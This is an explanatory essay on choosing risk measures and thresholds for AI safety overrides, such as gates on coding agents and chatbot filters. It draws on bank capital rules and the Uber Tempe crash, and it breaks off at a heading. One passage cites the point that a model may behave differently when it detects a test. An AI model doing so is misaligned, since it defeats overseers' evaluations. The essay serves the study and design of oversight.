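# Who should choose the risk measure in an AI system's safety override

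## What a safety override does and what a risk measure decides

A safety override is a mechanism that can block, halt or hand over an AI system's action or answer before it takes effect. In a driverless car it is the emergency brake. It may be a filter that withholds instructions for making explosives in a chatbot, or a check that stops a coding agent (a language model that runs commands on a computer by itself) from deleting a database.

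A safety override has to allow or block an action before anyone knows how it would turn out. It has only an estimate, such as a 1% chance that a command wipes the customer records and a 99% chance that it clears out some old log files. Somebody has to decide how to turn these possibilities into a yes or a no. Going by the average harm often gives the opposite answer to going by the worst possible harm. A risk measure is a rule that turns the full range of possible harms and their probabilities into one number. Each risk measure carries a risk attitude, which is how much more weight it gives bad outcomes than their probability alone would.

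That attitude could come from the developer who builds the system, the deployer who puts it into service, the user who gives it tasks, or a regulator acting for third parties, who are affected by the system but don't use it. These groups have no reason to choose the same attitude, because a needless block wastes the user's time, while a harm that the override fails to prevent may affect someone else.

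### The gate

Control engineers have long used safety overrides, which they call safety filters. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the idea to generative AI and splits the filter into three parts. A monitor takes the current situation and the proposed action and returns a number. An intervention scheme uses that number to allow or stop the action. If the action is stopped, a fallback policy supplies a replacement, such as braking the car or having the agent ask for permission. According to the same paper, guardrails for language models typically have only the monitor, so they don't specify what to do after it flags a problem. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) has nearly the same three parts and adds that most existing filters are binary, meaning they either leave the proposed action unchanged or replace it with the fallback.

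*AgentTrust* (2026) describes the gate in more detail for agents that use software tools. The gate receives a record of the proposed action that gives its type (such as file deletion, network request or credential access), the tool, a text description and the raw command. It uses this record and the session history to produce a risk level on a five-step scale from "none" to "critical", a confidence between 0 and 1, a written explanation, and a verdict. Of the four possible verdicts, "allow" and "warn" let the action run, "block" stops it, and "review" passes it to a human or to a second policy.

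Stopping is an action with consequences. Simeone's lecture notes, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), include abstention among the actions an agent can take. The designer can give it a negative value or the value of whatever the human does after taking over. If stopping counted as harmless, a gate that minimises harm would stop everything.

Fixed rules prohibit some actions regardless of their risk score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for a score before each tool call that reflects, among other things, what the action does, what it touches and whether untrusted text may have influenced it. But the score must not replace fixed prohibitions. For example, a company may forbid its agent to send personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, however low the score. The score determines whether an otherwise permitted action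 needs extra approval or closer logging. A typical override therefore combines a short list of bans with a score for other actions, and the choice of risk measure matters only for those other actions.

### Four separate choices

Someone who calls an override too strict or too lax may be objecting to any of four things: what counts as harm, which risk measure summarises it, the threshold above which the override blocks, or who may change these settings.

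What counts as harm is already contentious, because harms come in different kinds. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve System writing in their own names, point out that a single agent session can leak passwords, misdirect money and break a compliance rule. They see no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and say that fixing one anyway "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They would keep a separate limit for each kind of harm and give each limit an owner inside the firm: the treasury for money, the chief information security officer for data and the compliance office for rules. Only an enterprise risk committee could trade one off against another. The hard limits could not be traded off at all, and would be the responsibility of the board, the lawyers or the regulator.

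Google's filters for its Gemini models show the four choices in a deployed product. According to *Safety settings*, Google's documentation for developers who build on Gemini, Google fixes the list of harm categories, such as harassment, hate speech and dangerous content. The developer picks a threshold for each category, from "off" to "block most", and "off" is the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google always blocks some core harms, such as content that endangers children, and developers can't change that. The measure is also part of the design. The filter blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how severe it is. In the documentation's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many readers would find the second sentence worse.

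Google's cloud platform also makes the risk measure a setting. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a default method that uses both a probability score and a severity score, and an alternative that uses probability alone. Taken literally, this description means the default method blocks content when either score reaches the threshold, so very severe content would be blocked even if its probability score was low. The platform's web console offers only the probability version. Two companies can therefore choose what looks like the same threshold for the same model and get different rules, if one sets it in code and the other in the console. Users of the finished product cannot change these settings unless the developer gives them the controls.

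### Four measures

Z is the harm an action will do, an uncertain quantity where larger is worse, and α is the tail level, the fraction of worst cases that somebody has chosen to focus on, such as 5%. Designers mostly use four risk measures.

The expectation is the probability-weighted average of the possible harms z₁, z₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

E[Z] = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + …

Value at risk (VaR) is the level of harm that the action exceeds only with a small stated probability:

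VaR(Z) = the smallest z for which P(Z > z) ≤ α

Practitioners usually name it by the complement, so a "95% VaR" has a tail level of 5%.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst fraction α of cases. Formally it averages the VaR over all tail levels t from 0 up to α:

CVaR(Z) = (1/α) × ∫ VaRₜ(Z) dt, for t from 0 to α

This measure is the average of the worst outcomes, counted from the very worst until their probabilities add up to α. Banks call it expected shortfall, and their international regulators have adopted it in place of VaR for market risk.

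The worst-case measure is the largest harm considered possible, whatever its probability:

Worst case(Z) = the largest z for which P(Z = z) > 0

The expectation and the worst case both have obvious faults as risk measures. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average. A car designed around the worst case "would never leave the garage". CVaR covers the range of attitudes to risk between these two with a single parameter, the tail level. At a tail level of 100% it is the expectation, and it approaches the worst case as the tail level shrinks towards zero.

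Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, reach the same middle ground from control engineering. They argue that worst-case safety analysis can yield controllers that are too cautious, while the probability of failure alone gives little information about how bad the failure would be. They call a starting state safe if the system can keep the CVaR of its largest departure from normal operation at or below a threshold. In their storm drain example, pipes that could carry the worst conceivable flow may cost too much, but a city can design for the average peak water level in the worst 5% or 1% of storms.

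### Three actions, one threshold

Suppose an agent proposes three actions. Action A has a 20% chance of causing harm of size 10. Action B has a 1% chance of causing harm of size 150. Action C has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm of size 10,000. Each action is otherwise harmless. The override blocks any action whose risk measure exceeds 5.

| Measure | A | B | C | Blocked at a threshold of 5 |
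|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 | 1.5 | 0.01 | none |
| 95% VaR | 10 | 0 | 0 | A |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 10 | 30 | 0.2 | A and B |
| Worst case | 10 | 150 | 10,000 | A, B and C |

The CVaR of B is the average harm in its worst 5% of cases. These are the 1% in which B does harm of 150 and another 4% in which it does none, so the average is 150 × 1/5 = 30. A does harm so often that all of its worst 5% of cases are harmful, and their average is 10.

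Each measure blocks a different set of actions. The measures also rank the actions differently, and changing a threshold doesn't change the ranking. A is riskiest by expectation, B by CVaR, and C by the worst case. Lowering the threshold on the expectation sometimes removes a disagreement about what to block. With a threshold of 1, for example, the expectation also blocks A and B. But a deployer who accepts frequent small harms may want to block only B. A CVaR threshold of 20 does this, whereas no threshold on the expectation blocks B but allows A, because A's expectation is higher.

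The size of the costs beyond the tail level doesn't affect VaR, as the zeros for B and C show. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two options. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At a tail level of 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second despite its 20% chance of catastrophe, while a robot that minimises CVaR picks the first.

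In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the same switch of risk measure determines whether a whole deployment passes. They model a fleet of customer-service agents with a limit of $2,500 on financial harm per session, using illustrative numbers. Without safeguards, the 99% VaR is about $17,000 and the expected shortfall is about $166,000. As the operator adds human review and the ability to undo actions, the VaR falls below the limit and the deployment passes that test. The expected shortfall levels off above the same limit, so the deployment never passes under that measure, because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000 each still get through.

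### What makes a measure coherent

Comparisons of these measures on their own merits, apart from anyone's attitude to risk, usually start from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999). It proposes four properties for measures of financial risk and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. To apply these properties to robots, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate. They treat the robot's risk as the size of the deposit needed to satisfy the agency that the owner can pay for whatever goes wrong.

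- Monotonicity: if one action does at least as much harm as another however things turn out, its risk must be at least as high.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain harm of fixed size raises the risk by exactly that size.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every possible harm doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two actions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

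A popular rule in robotics, which adds the variance of the costs to their average, violates the seemingly obvious requirement of monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers across the same four equally likely conditions. The first costs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its costs are more spread out, so it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.4375. The robot prefers the lower score and so picks the worse controller.

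The expectation, CVaR and the worst case have all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. Suppose two independent actions each have a 4% chance of causing harm of 150. Each action alone has a 95% VaR of 0, because 4% is below the 5% tail level. The chance that at least one of them causes harm is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the VaR of the pair is 150. An override that checked the actions one at a time would measure each one's risk as 0 and allow both.

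CVaR gives each action a risk of 120 and the pair a risk of about 155, well under the sum of 240. Checking each step separately can still fail under any measure, because two actions can each stay below a threshold that they exceed together. But because CVaR is subadditive, the combined risk is never more than the sum of the separate risks. A designer can therefore give an agent a risk budget for a whole task, subtract the risk of each step, and know that the total is no larger than the budget. VaR doesn't give this guarantee, because the combined risk can exceed the sum.

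Coherent measures also have a second description, and it says something about what a cautious attitude amounts to. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, every coherent measure equals the highest expected harm over some set Q of probability distributions:

risk(Z) = the maximum of E_q[Z] over all distributions q in Q

For the expectation, Q contains only the original estimate. For the worst case, it contains every distribution over the outcomes considered possible. For CVaR, it contains every distribution that multiplies the original probabilities by no more than 1/α, which is twenty at a tail level of 5%. Raising B's 1% to 20% gives an expected harm of 20% of 150, or 30, which matches the table above. Choosing CVaR at 5% therefore means deciding as if bad outcomes might be up to twenty times as likely as the monitor's estimate. That is a natural worry when the estimate comes from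 another AI model. If an attacker is trying to cause the harm, Nagaraj and Lee suggest treating the distributions in Q as the attacker's options, each rated by the effort it takes.

VaR has no such description. Simeone shows that it is the worst case left after discarding the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of α. The disaster in action B has a probability of only 1%, so it can be discarded, but the 20% outcome in action A is too likely to discard.

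Majumdar and Pavone want risk measures for robots to have two more properties. Risks that always rise and fall together should get no discount when combined, and two actions with the same distribution of harm should get the same risk. Every measure that meets all six conditions is a weighted mix of CVaRs at different tail levels. This narrows the choice considerably but leaves the weights open, and Majumdar and Pavone say the agency's choice would depend on its attitude to risk. Risk-weighted expected utility, a related rule from philosophy, lets the weight of an outcome depend on how it ranks among the others.

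The four conditions have critics. Subadditivity assumes that combining risks never creates new ones, but Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that bank mergers can create new risks. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that the condition means much for low-level tasks such as keeping a robot's torso upright, where nobody could run the parts separately. Nagaraj and Lee go further for AI agents, accepting only monotonicity without reservation. They think translation invariance fails because an hour of human review or a rollback system removes an uncertain share of the harm, not a fixed amount. They drop positive homogeneity because twice as many agents can do more than twice the damage once the reviewers are overloaded. Subadditivity holds in theory, but agents that run on one shared model tend to fail together, so spreading work across them does not reduce the risk.

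These objections count against treating coherence as sufficient reason to approve a risk measure. They do much less to defend VaR, whose problem with the ten-billion option is unrelated to mergers or shared models.

### When the measure hardly matters

Many overrides face a simpler situation than the three actions above. The harm either happens or it doesn't, and it is about as bad each time. Call its size L and its probability p. Then:

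- the expectation is p × L;
- the VaR is L if p is greater than α, and otherwise 0;
- the CVaR is L × min(1, p/α);
- the worst case is L whenever p is above zero.

With the loss L fixed, expectation, VaR and CVaR depend only on its probability p, and none of them falls as p rises. A threshold on any of them is therefore a cutoff on p. If L is 100 and the tail level is 5%, an expectation threshold of 1 and a CVaR threshold of 20 both block an action when p exceeds 1%. A committee arguing over which of these two measures to adopt would therefore be arguing over the cutoff. CVaR reaches its maximum, L, once p equals the tail level, so it cannot express a higher cutoff. VaR offers only one cutoff, the tail level itself. The worst-case measure blocks whenever p is above zero, which is true of almost every real action.

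If an action's total chance of doing harm is below the tail level α, CVaR equals the expectation divided by α, because the worst cases that CVaR averages include all the harm. This holds even when the harm can come in many sizes. In the table, where α is 5%, CVaR is twenty times the expectation for B (30 against 1.5) and C (0.2 against 0.01). Only A differs, because its 20% chance of harm exceeds the tail level. A designer who switches from the expectation to CVaR at 5% to guard against rare disasters may therefore be disappointed. Among actions that seldom do harm, the switch leaves the order unchanged and has the same effect as dividing the threshold by twenty. The order can change only if the tail level is smaller than the chance of harm for at least some of the actions.

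A robot experiment suggests that other parts of the gate can matter more than the risk measure. Han and Zhu (2026), in *RCSP*, built a planner for robots that move among moving obstacles. It predicts several ways the obstacles might move, scores each possible command by its progress minus the CVaR of its danger, and passes the highest-scoring command through a fixed safety filter that checks clearance. In 60 simulated runs through narrow passages, both versions that used CVaR with the filter reached the goal every time. A version that used average danger with the same filter collided once, and CVaR without the filter collided in 28 runs. One collision in 60 is too few to separate the two measures, but removing the filter clearly led to more collisions.

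### Where to put the threshold

If a yes-or-no harm turns the whole question into a cutoff on probability, there is a standard way to derive the cutoff. Let *B* be the cost of a needless block and *H* the cost of a missed harm (*B* is a cost here and has nothing to do with action B). If the override blocks, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × *B*. If it lets the action through, the expected cost is p × *H*. Blocking is cheaper when p × *H* is greater than (1 − p) × *B*, which rearranges to:

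block when p > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If a missed harm is as bad as a needless block, the cutoff is 50%. If it is 9 times as bad, the cutoff is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. This rule assumes that whoever sets the cutoff is neutral about risk and counts everyone's losses. The choice of who sets it matters because of the second assumption. Suppose a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block, but about nine tenths of the harm falls on third parties. The developer counts only the share that comes back as lawsuits and lost customers, which is 9 times as bad as a needless block. The developer would then set the cutoff at 10% instead of 1%, without miscalculating or having an unusual attitude to risk.

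Over-refusal is blocking a harmless action or refusing a harmless request, and a missed harm is a harmful action or answer that the override lets through. Lowering a given monitor's cutoff increases over-refusal and reduces missed harms, so reducing both requires a better monitor.

How often each mistake occurs depends heavily on the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and only 1% of harmless ones. If an agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, the monitor flags 99 of the 100 harmful actions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 9% of its 1,098 flags are right. If 10,000 of the actions were harmful, about 92% of the same monitor's flags would be right. A monitor's accuracy in a test, where perhaps half the examples are harmful, is therefore a poor guide to how annoying it will be in service. The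 base rate also affects where the cutoff should be. In the first case, a flagged action has a 9% chance of being harmful, so blocking it makes sense only if a missed harm is more than about ten times as bad as a needless block.

This arithmetic depends on p being calibrated. Simeone calls a predictor calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns a given probability, the event happens that often. If the monitor outputs 5% when the true probability is 20%, even a carefully derived cutoff is in the wrong place. Calibration alone is not enough, because a monitor that ignored the action and always returned the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, yet the override would then block every action or none.

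The number of sessions also matters. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, human review cannot reduce the chance of an irreversible catastrophe below about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions. That rate meets a limit of one in 1,000, but at a million sessions a year it means about 660 catastrophes. For harm of that kind, they would remove the agent's ability to perform the action instead of trying to find the right threshold.

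## Bank capital rules: regulators replace value at risk with expected shortfall

Regulators require banks that trade shares, bonds and derivatives to fund part of this trading with capital, the owners' money, which absorbs trading losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A risk measure determines how much capital a bank needs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards, decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the banks' name for CVaR. The committee published its reasons and invited comments on its drafts, so outsiders can see who chose the measure and why.

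### What went wrong with VaR

A 1996 amendment to the Basel rules let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The models estimated a 99% VaR, the loss that a bank's trading positions had only a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days. In the 2008 financial crisis, the required capital was not enough to absorb the losses. The Basel Committee patched the rules in July 2009, began a full review and published a first consultation paper in May 2012. The second paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), sets out the case against VaR.

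One complaint was that VaR ignores the size of the losses beyond it and so encouraged banks to risk rare but very large losses. Suppose a trading desk insures investors against a company's default and has a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million over the ten days. Its 99% VaR is zero and would still be zero if the possible loss were $1 billion, so under this measure alone the desk could sell ten times as much insurance without needing more capital.

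Two other faults had more to do with how banks used VaR. The models relied on fairly recent prices, so the capital requirement was low in the calm years before the crisis and rose during it. They also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, but in the crisis banks were stuck with some positions for much longer. An expected shortfall calculated from calm prices over ten days would probably have been too low as well.

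### The new measure and its calibration

The committee chose a 97.5% expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. It picked this level to capture about as much risk as the 99% VaR, and expected more stable results. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are nearly equal: the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected shortfall is 2.34. The second figure is the height of the standard normal curve at its 97.5% point (0.0584) divided by the tail probability (0.025). The change matters when extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution implies.

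| Distribution of losses | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 standard deviations | 2.34 standard deviations |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, three degrees of freedom) | 2.62 standard deviations | 2.91 standard deviations |
| 0.8% chance of losing $100 million | 0 | $32 million |
| 1.2% chance of losing $100 million | $100 million | $48 million |

For the heavy-tailed curve, expected shortfall is 11% higher than VaR. For the insurance desk, VaR is zero and expected shortfall is $32 million, which would rise to $320 million if the possible loss were $1 billion. But expected shortfall is not always the stricter measure. In the last row it is lower than VaR, because VaR jumps from zero to $100 million once the chance of the loss passes 1%, while expected shortfall still averages in the 1.3% of cases where nothing happens.

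To deal with the calm-year problem, the committee proposed that each bank search the years since at least 2005 for the twelve months that would have been worst for its current portfolio. Many instruments don't have price histories that long. The bank would therefore search with a reduced set of risk factors (the interest rates, share prices and other quantities that drive its losses) and scale up the result:

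ES = ES(reduced set, stressed year) × ES(full set, current year) / ES(reduced set, current year)

Suppose the reduced set gives $80 million in the stressed year and $25 million in the current one, and the full set gives $30 million in the current one. The result is 80 × 30 / 25, or $96 million. With these invented figures, using the stressed year more than triples the full set's $30 million, a much bigger effect than the 11% from changing the measure.

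The Basel Committee also took some judgements away from the banks. It replaced the ten-day assumption with a range of periods, which it assigned to broad types of risk. The longest period was a year in the 2013 draft and 120 days in the final standard. A bank may be right that it could sell a position quickly on its own, but many banks holding similar positions cannot all sell at once. A public body therefore has good reason to set the periods even when every bank is competent and honest. The committee also thought the old rules relied too heavily on internal models that "reflect a private view of risk". Under the new rules, supervisors can approve models for individual trading desks. A desk whose model fails the tests has to use the standardised approach, a formula whose parameters regulators set.

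### Checking expected shortfall against outcomes

The main technical objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to backtest, or compare with what happened afterwards. Backtesting VaR mostly means counting the days when losses exceed it, which should be about two or three in 250 trading days for an accurate one-day 99% VaR. To check a 97.5% expected shortfall, a supervisor has to compare it with the average loss on the worst six or so days of the year, and one extreme day can dominate that average.

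Expected shortfall also has the mathematical drawback of not being elicitable. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if some scoring rule gives its true value the best average score. For 99% VaR, one such rule penalizes a forecaster 99 points for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 point for every dollar by which the loss is below it. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is the 99% VaR. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) showed that no such rule exists for expected shortfall.

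A small example shows why. Portfolio F always loses $10 million. Portfolio G has a 1.25% chance of losing $20 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both have a 97.5% expected shortfall of $10 million, so a working scoring rule would have to give the forecast "10" the best average score for each. If a coin toss decides whether a bank holds F or G, the average score of any forecast is the mean of its scores for F and G, so "10" must still be best. But the worst 2.5% of cases now consist of 0.625% with a loss of $20 million and 1.875% with a loss of $10 million, so the expected shortfall is $12.5 million and the rule would give the best average score to a wrong forecast.

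Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, found a way round this by scoring forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall together. In the example, the 97.5% VaR is $10 million for F and zero for G, so the right pair of forecasts is different for each portfolio and the contradiction disappears. A formula that Nagaraj and Lee take from Rockafellar and Uryasev shows how closely the two measures are linked:

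CVaR(Z) = the minimum, over all numbers η, of η + E[max(Z − η, 0)] / α

The η that gives the minimum is the VaR, and the minimum is the CVaR. Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Back-testing Expected Shortfall*, argued instead that elicitability matters for ranking rival models, but that a supervisor mainly needs to reject bad ones. They proposed tests that do this for expected shortfall.

The regulators compromised by using expected shortfall to set capital and VaR to backtest the models. Under the final standard, a desk has to switch to the standardised approach if, within a year, its losses exceed the 99% VaR on more than 12 days or the 97.5% VaR on more than 30. An accurate model would produce about 2.5 and 6 such days, respectively. The committee preferred expected shortfall because it reflects the size of losses beyond VaR, but counting the days hardly tests their size. Two models with the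 same VaR forecasts get the same result, even if one forecasts twice the expected shortfall of the other.

### Who chose the measure and who pays for extreme losses

In 2013 the committee had members from 27 jurisdictions, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and much of western Europe. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank were among the observers. The members were unelected officials, and their standards have legal force only where national authorities adopt them. Anyone could comment on the October 2013 draft until the end of January 2014.

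A bank's losses fall first on its shareholders. Once the capital is gone, they fall on creditors, on deposit insurance funds and, if the state rescues the bank, on taxpayers. Shareholders have limited liability, so after losing their investment they lose nothing more, whether the remaining losses are $1 million or $10 billion. A risk measure that ignores the size of losses beyond some point therefore suits shareholders much better than it suits whoever pays for the rest. This seems a stronger argument for letting a public body choose the measure than the claim that regulators understand risk better than banks do.

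But the people who pay for the rest have had only a small part in the process. When the EU prepared to soften the rules in 2026, it held a two-month consultation and had further exchanges with those directly affected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lists them as the EU's banking authority, the European Central Bank, member states and industry associations. Governments and supervisors represented depositors and taxpayers only indirectly.

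### Adoption in 2026

The committee adopted the new standard in January 2016 and expected national supervisors to implement it within three years, according to *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. After technical problems with the calibration, the committee issued a final version in January 2019. It set a new deadline of 2022, then moved it to 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have implemented the rules, which bankers call the FRTB (Fundamental Review of the Trading Book). The UK expects to apply the standardised approach from 2027 and internal models from 2028.

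The EU wrote the rules into law in 2024, then postponed them twice. Under the regulation the Commission adopted in June 2026, they are to apply from January 2027, with three years of relief. A bank whose capital requirement would rise can offset the increase with a multiplier, recalculated every three months, so the new measure need not raise its requirement before the end of 2029. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* justifies the relief by citing competition with banks in countries that have delayed the reform, and does not defend VaR. The banks' association AFME (2026) welcomed the multiplier. Permanent changes are also under discussion. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported in December that banks wanted the rules to recognise more of the benefit of spreading risk across types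 of asset.

US banks still calculate VaR. A first attempt to change the rules failed in 2023 because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Regulators made a new proposal in March 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes expected shortfall as a measure that "better accounts for tail risk", the same argument the committee made 14 years earlier. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote that month.

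Anyone judging how cautious a rule is needs to know the threshold and any later adjustments, as well as the published risk measure. *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, reproduces US estimates of the proposed rules' effects. Risk-weighted assets for market risk, which determine the capital requirement for trading, would rise from $453 billion to $546 billion at the largest bank holding companies. But together with proposed changes to stress tests and to a surcharge on the biggest banks, the rules would lower the overall requirement for the highest-quality capital by 4.8%. Regulators can therefore adopt a measure that gives more weight to extreme losses and still require less capital.

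Even where the rules apply, many banks avoid calculating expected shortfall for capital purposes. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS had opted for the standardised approach. Regulators used expected shortfall to calibrate that approach, but the banks only apply the resulting formula. In *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026), risk managers predict that the planned reforms will only slightly increase the use of internal models.

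### Where the comparison with AI overrides fails

Bank capital absorbs losses but does not block trades, so a trader can still make a risky trade if the bank has enough capital to support it. If the risk measure is too cautious, trading becomes more expensive, but there is no count of refused harmless trades to compare with an AI system's over-refusal. If the measure is too lax, capital still covers part of the loss. A safety override has no such reserve, so users or third parties bear all of any harm it misses.

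Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. A bank's reserve can replace lost money, but no reserve can make a leaked dataset secret again. They also doubt that past losses are as useful a guide for agents as for banks, because harmful actions are rare, attackers adapt to defences, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Developers of agents have no period like the banks' worst twelve months since 2005 to calibrate against.

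But banks' own records are not always reliable. The Basel Committee noted that the prices of some complex credit products barely moved before the crisis, so their history gave little warning of the losses. Still, a bank sees how its trades turn out, including those its model rated as risky. When an override blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done harm. The developer can count the harms that the override failed to prevent, but has to estimate how many of the blocks were needed, for example by having people review them or by running the blocked actions in a sandbox.

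## Emergency braking in driverless cars

A driverless car's emergency brake is a safety override that has a second or two to decide whether to stop the car. Failing to brake for someone in the road may kill them, while braking hard for a drifting plastic bag may hurt the passengers and cause the car behind to run into them. Engineers can recognise a needless stop more easily here than in most AI systems, because the car's cameras record whether anything was in the way. A fatal crash in 2018 revealed how one company had weighed the risk of failing to brake against the risk of braking needlessly. Since then, regulators in the United States and Britain have begun to set that balance themselves.

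### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own automated driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, and the table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

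| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None, because she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | None; the software assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | None; it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
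| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | None, for the same reason |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0 | 39 mph | | Impact |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 107 metres away. It could have stopped in about 41 metres, even within the limits that Uber had set on its braking. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

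Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held back the brakes for a second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

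Like VaR, this last rule is flawed because the size of the harm makes no difference beyond a certain point. Once a crash was unavoidable, hitting someone at 40 mph counted as no worse in the design than hitting them at 20 mph, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive the slower impact.

The delay alone does not explain Herzberg's death. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if braking had started then and built up at 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. The car's last chance to stop within Uber's original limits had passed about two seconds before impact. At that point the software was still predicting that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane, so a better monitor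 would have helped more than a different threshold.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

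The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors they listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Uber was relying on the operator to brake when its software would not, yet it had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

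Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. It had removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable. The software kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and took into account that people might cross anywhere. Uber also worked with Volvo to keep the car's factory emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at 25 mph. A car at that speed needs far less distance to stop and can wait longer before braking, so the result is weak evidence of how many needless stops the same settings would cause at 45 mph.

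Uber chose the original balance between needless braking and failing to brake without needing anyone else's approval. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing, and there was no federal standard for emergency brakes or automated driving. Needless braking would have made the ride rougher and slowed Uber's development, and might have injured people in the cars behind. In 25 of the 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars since September 2016, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car, though the count doesn't separate out any that followed needless braking. Failing to brake harmed a pedestrian, who had no say in the settings.

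### A worst case with limits

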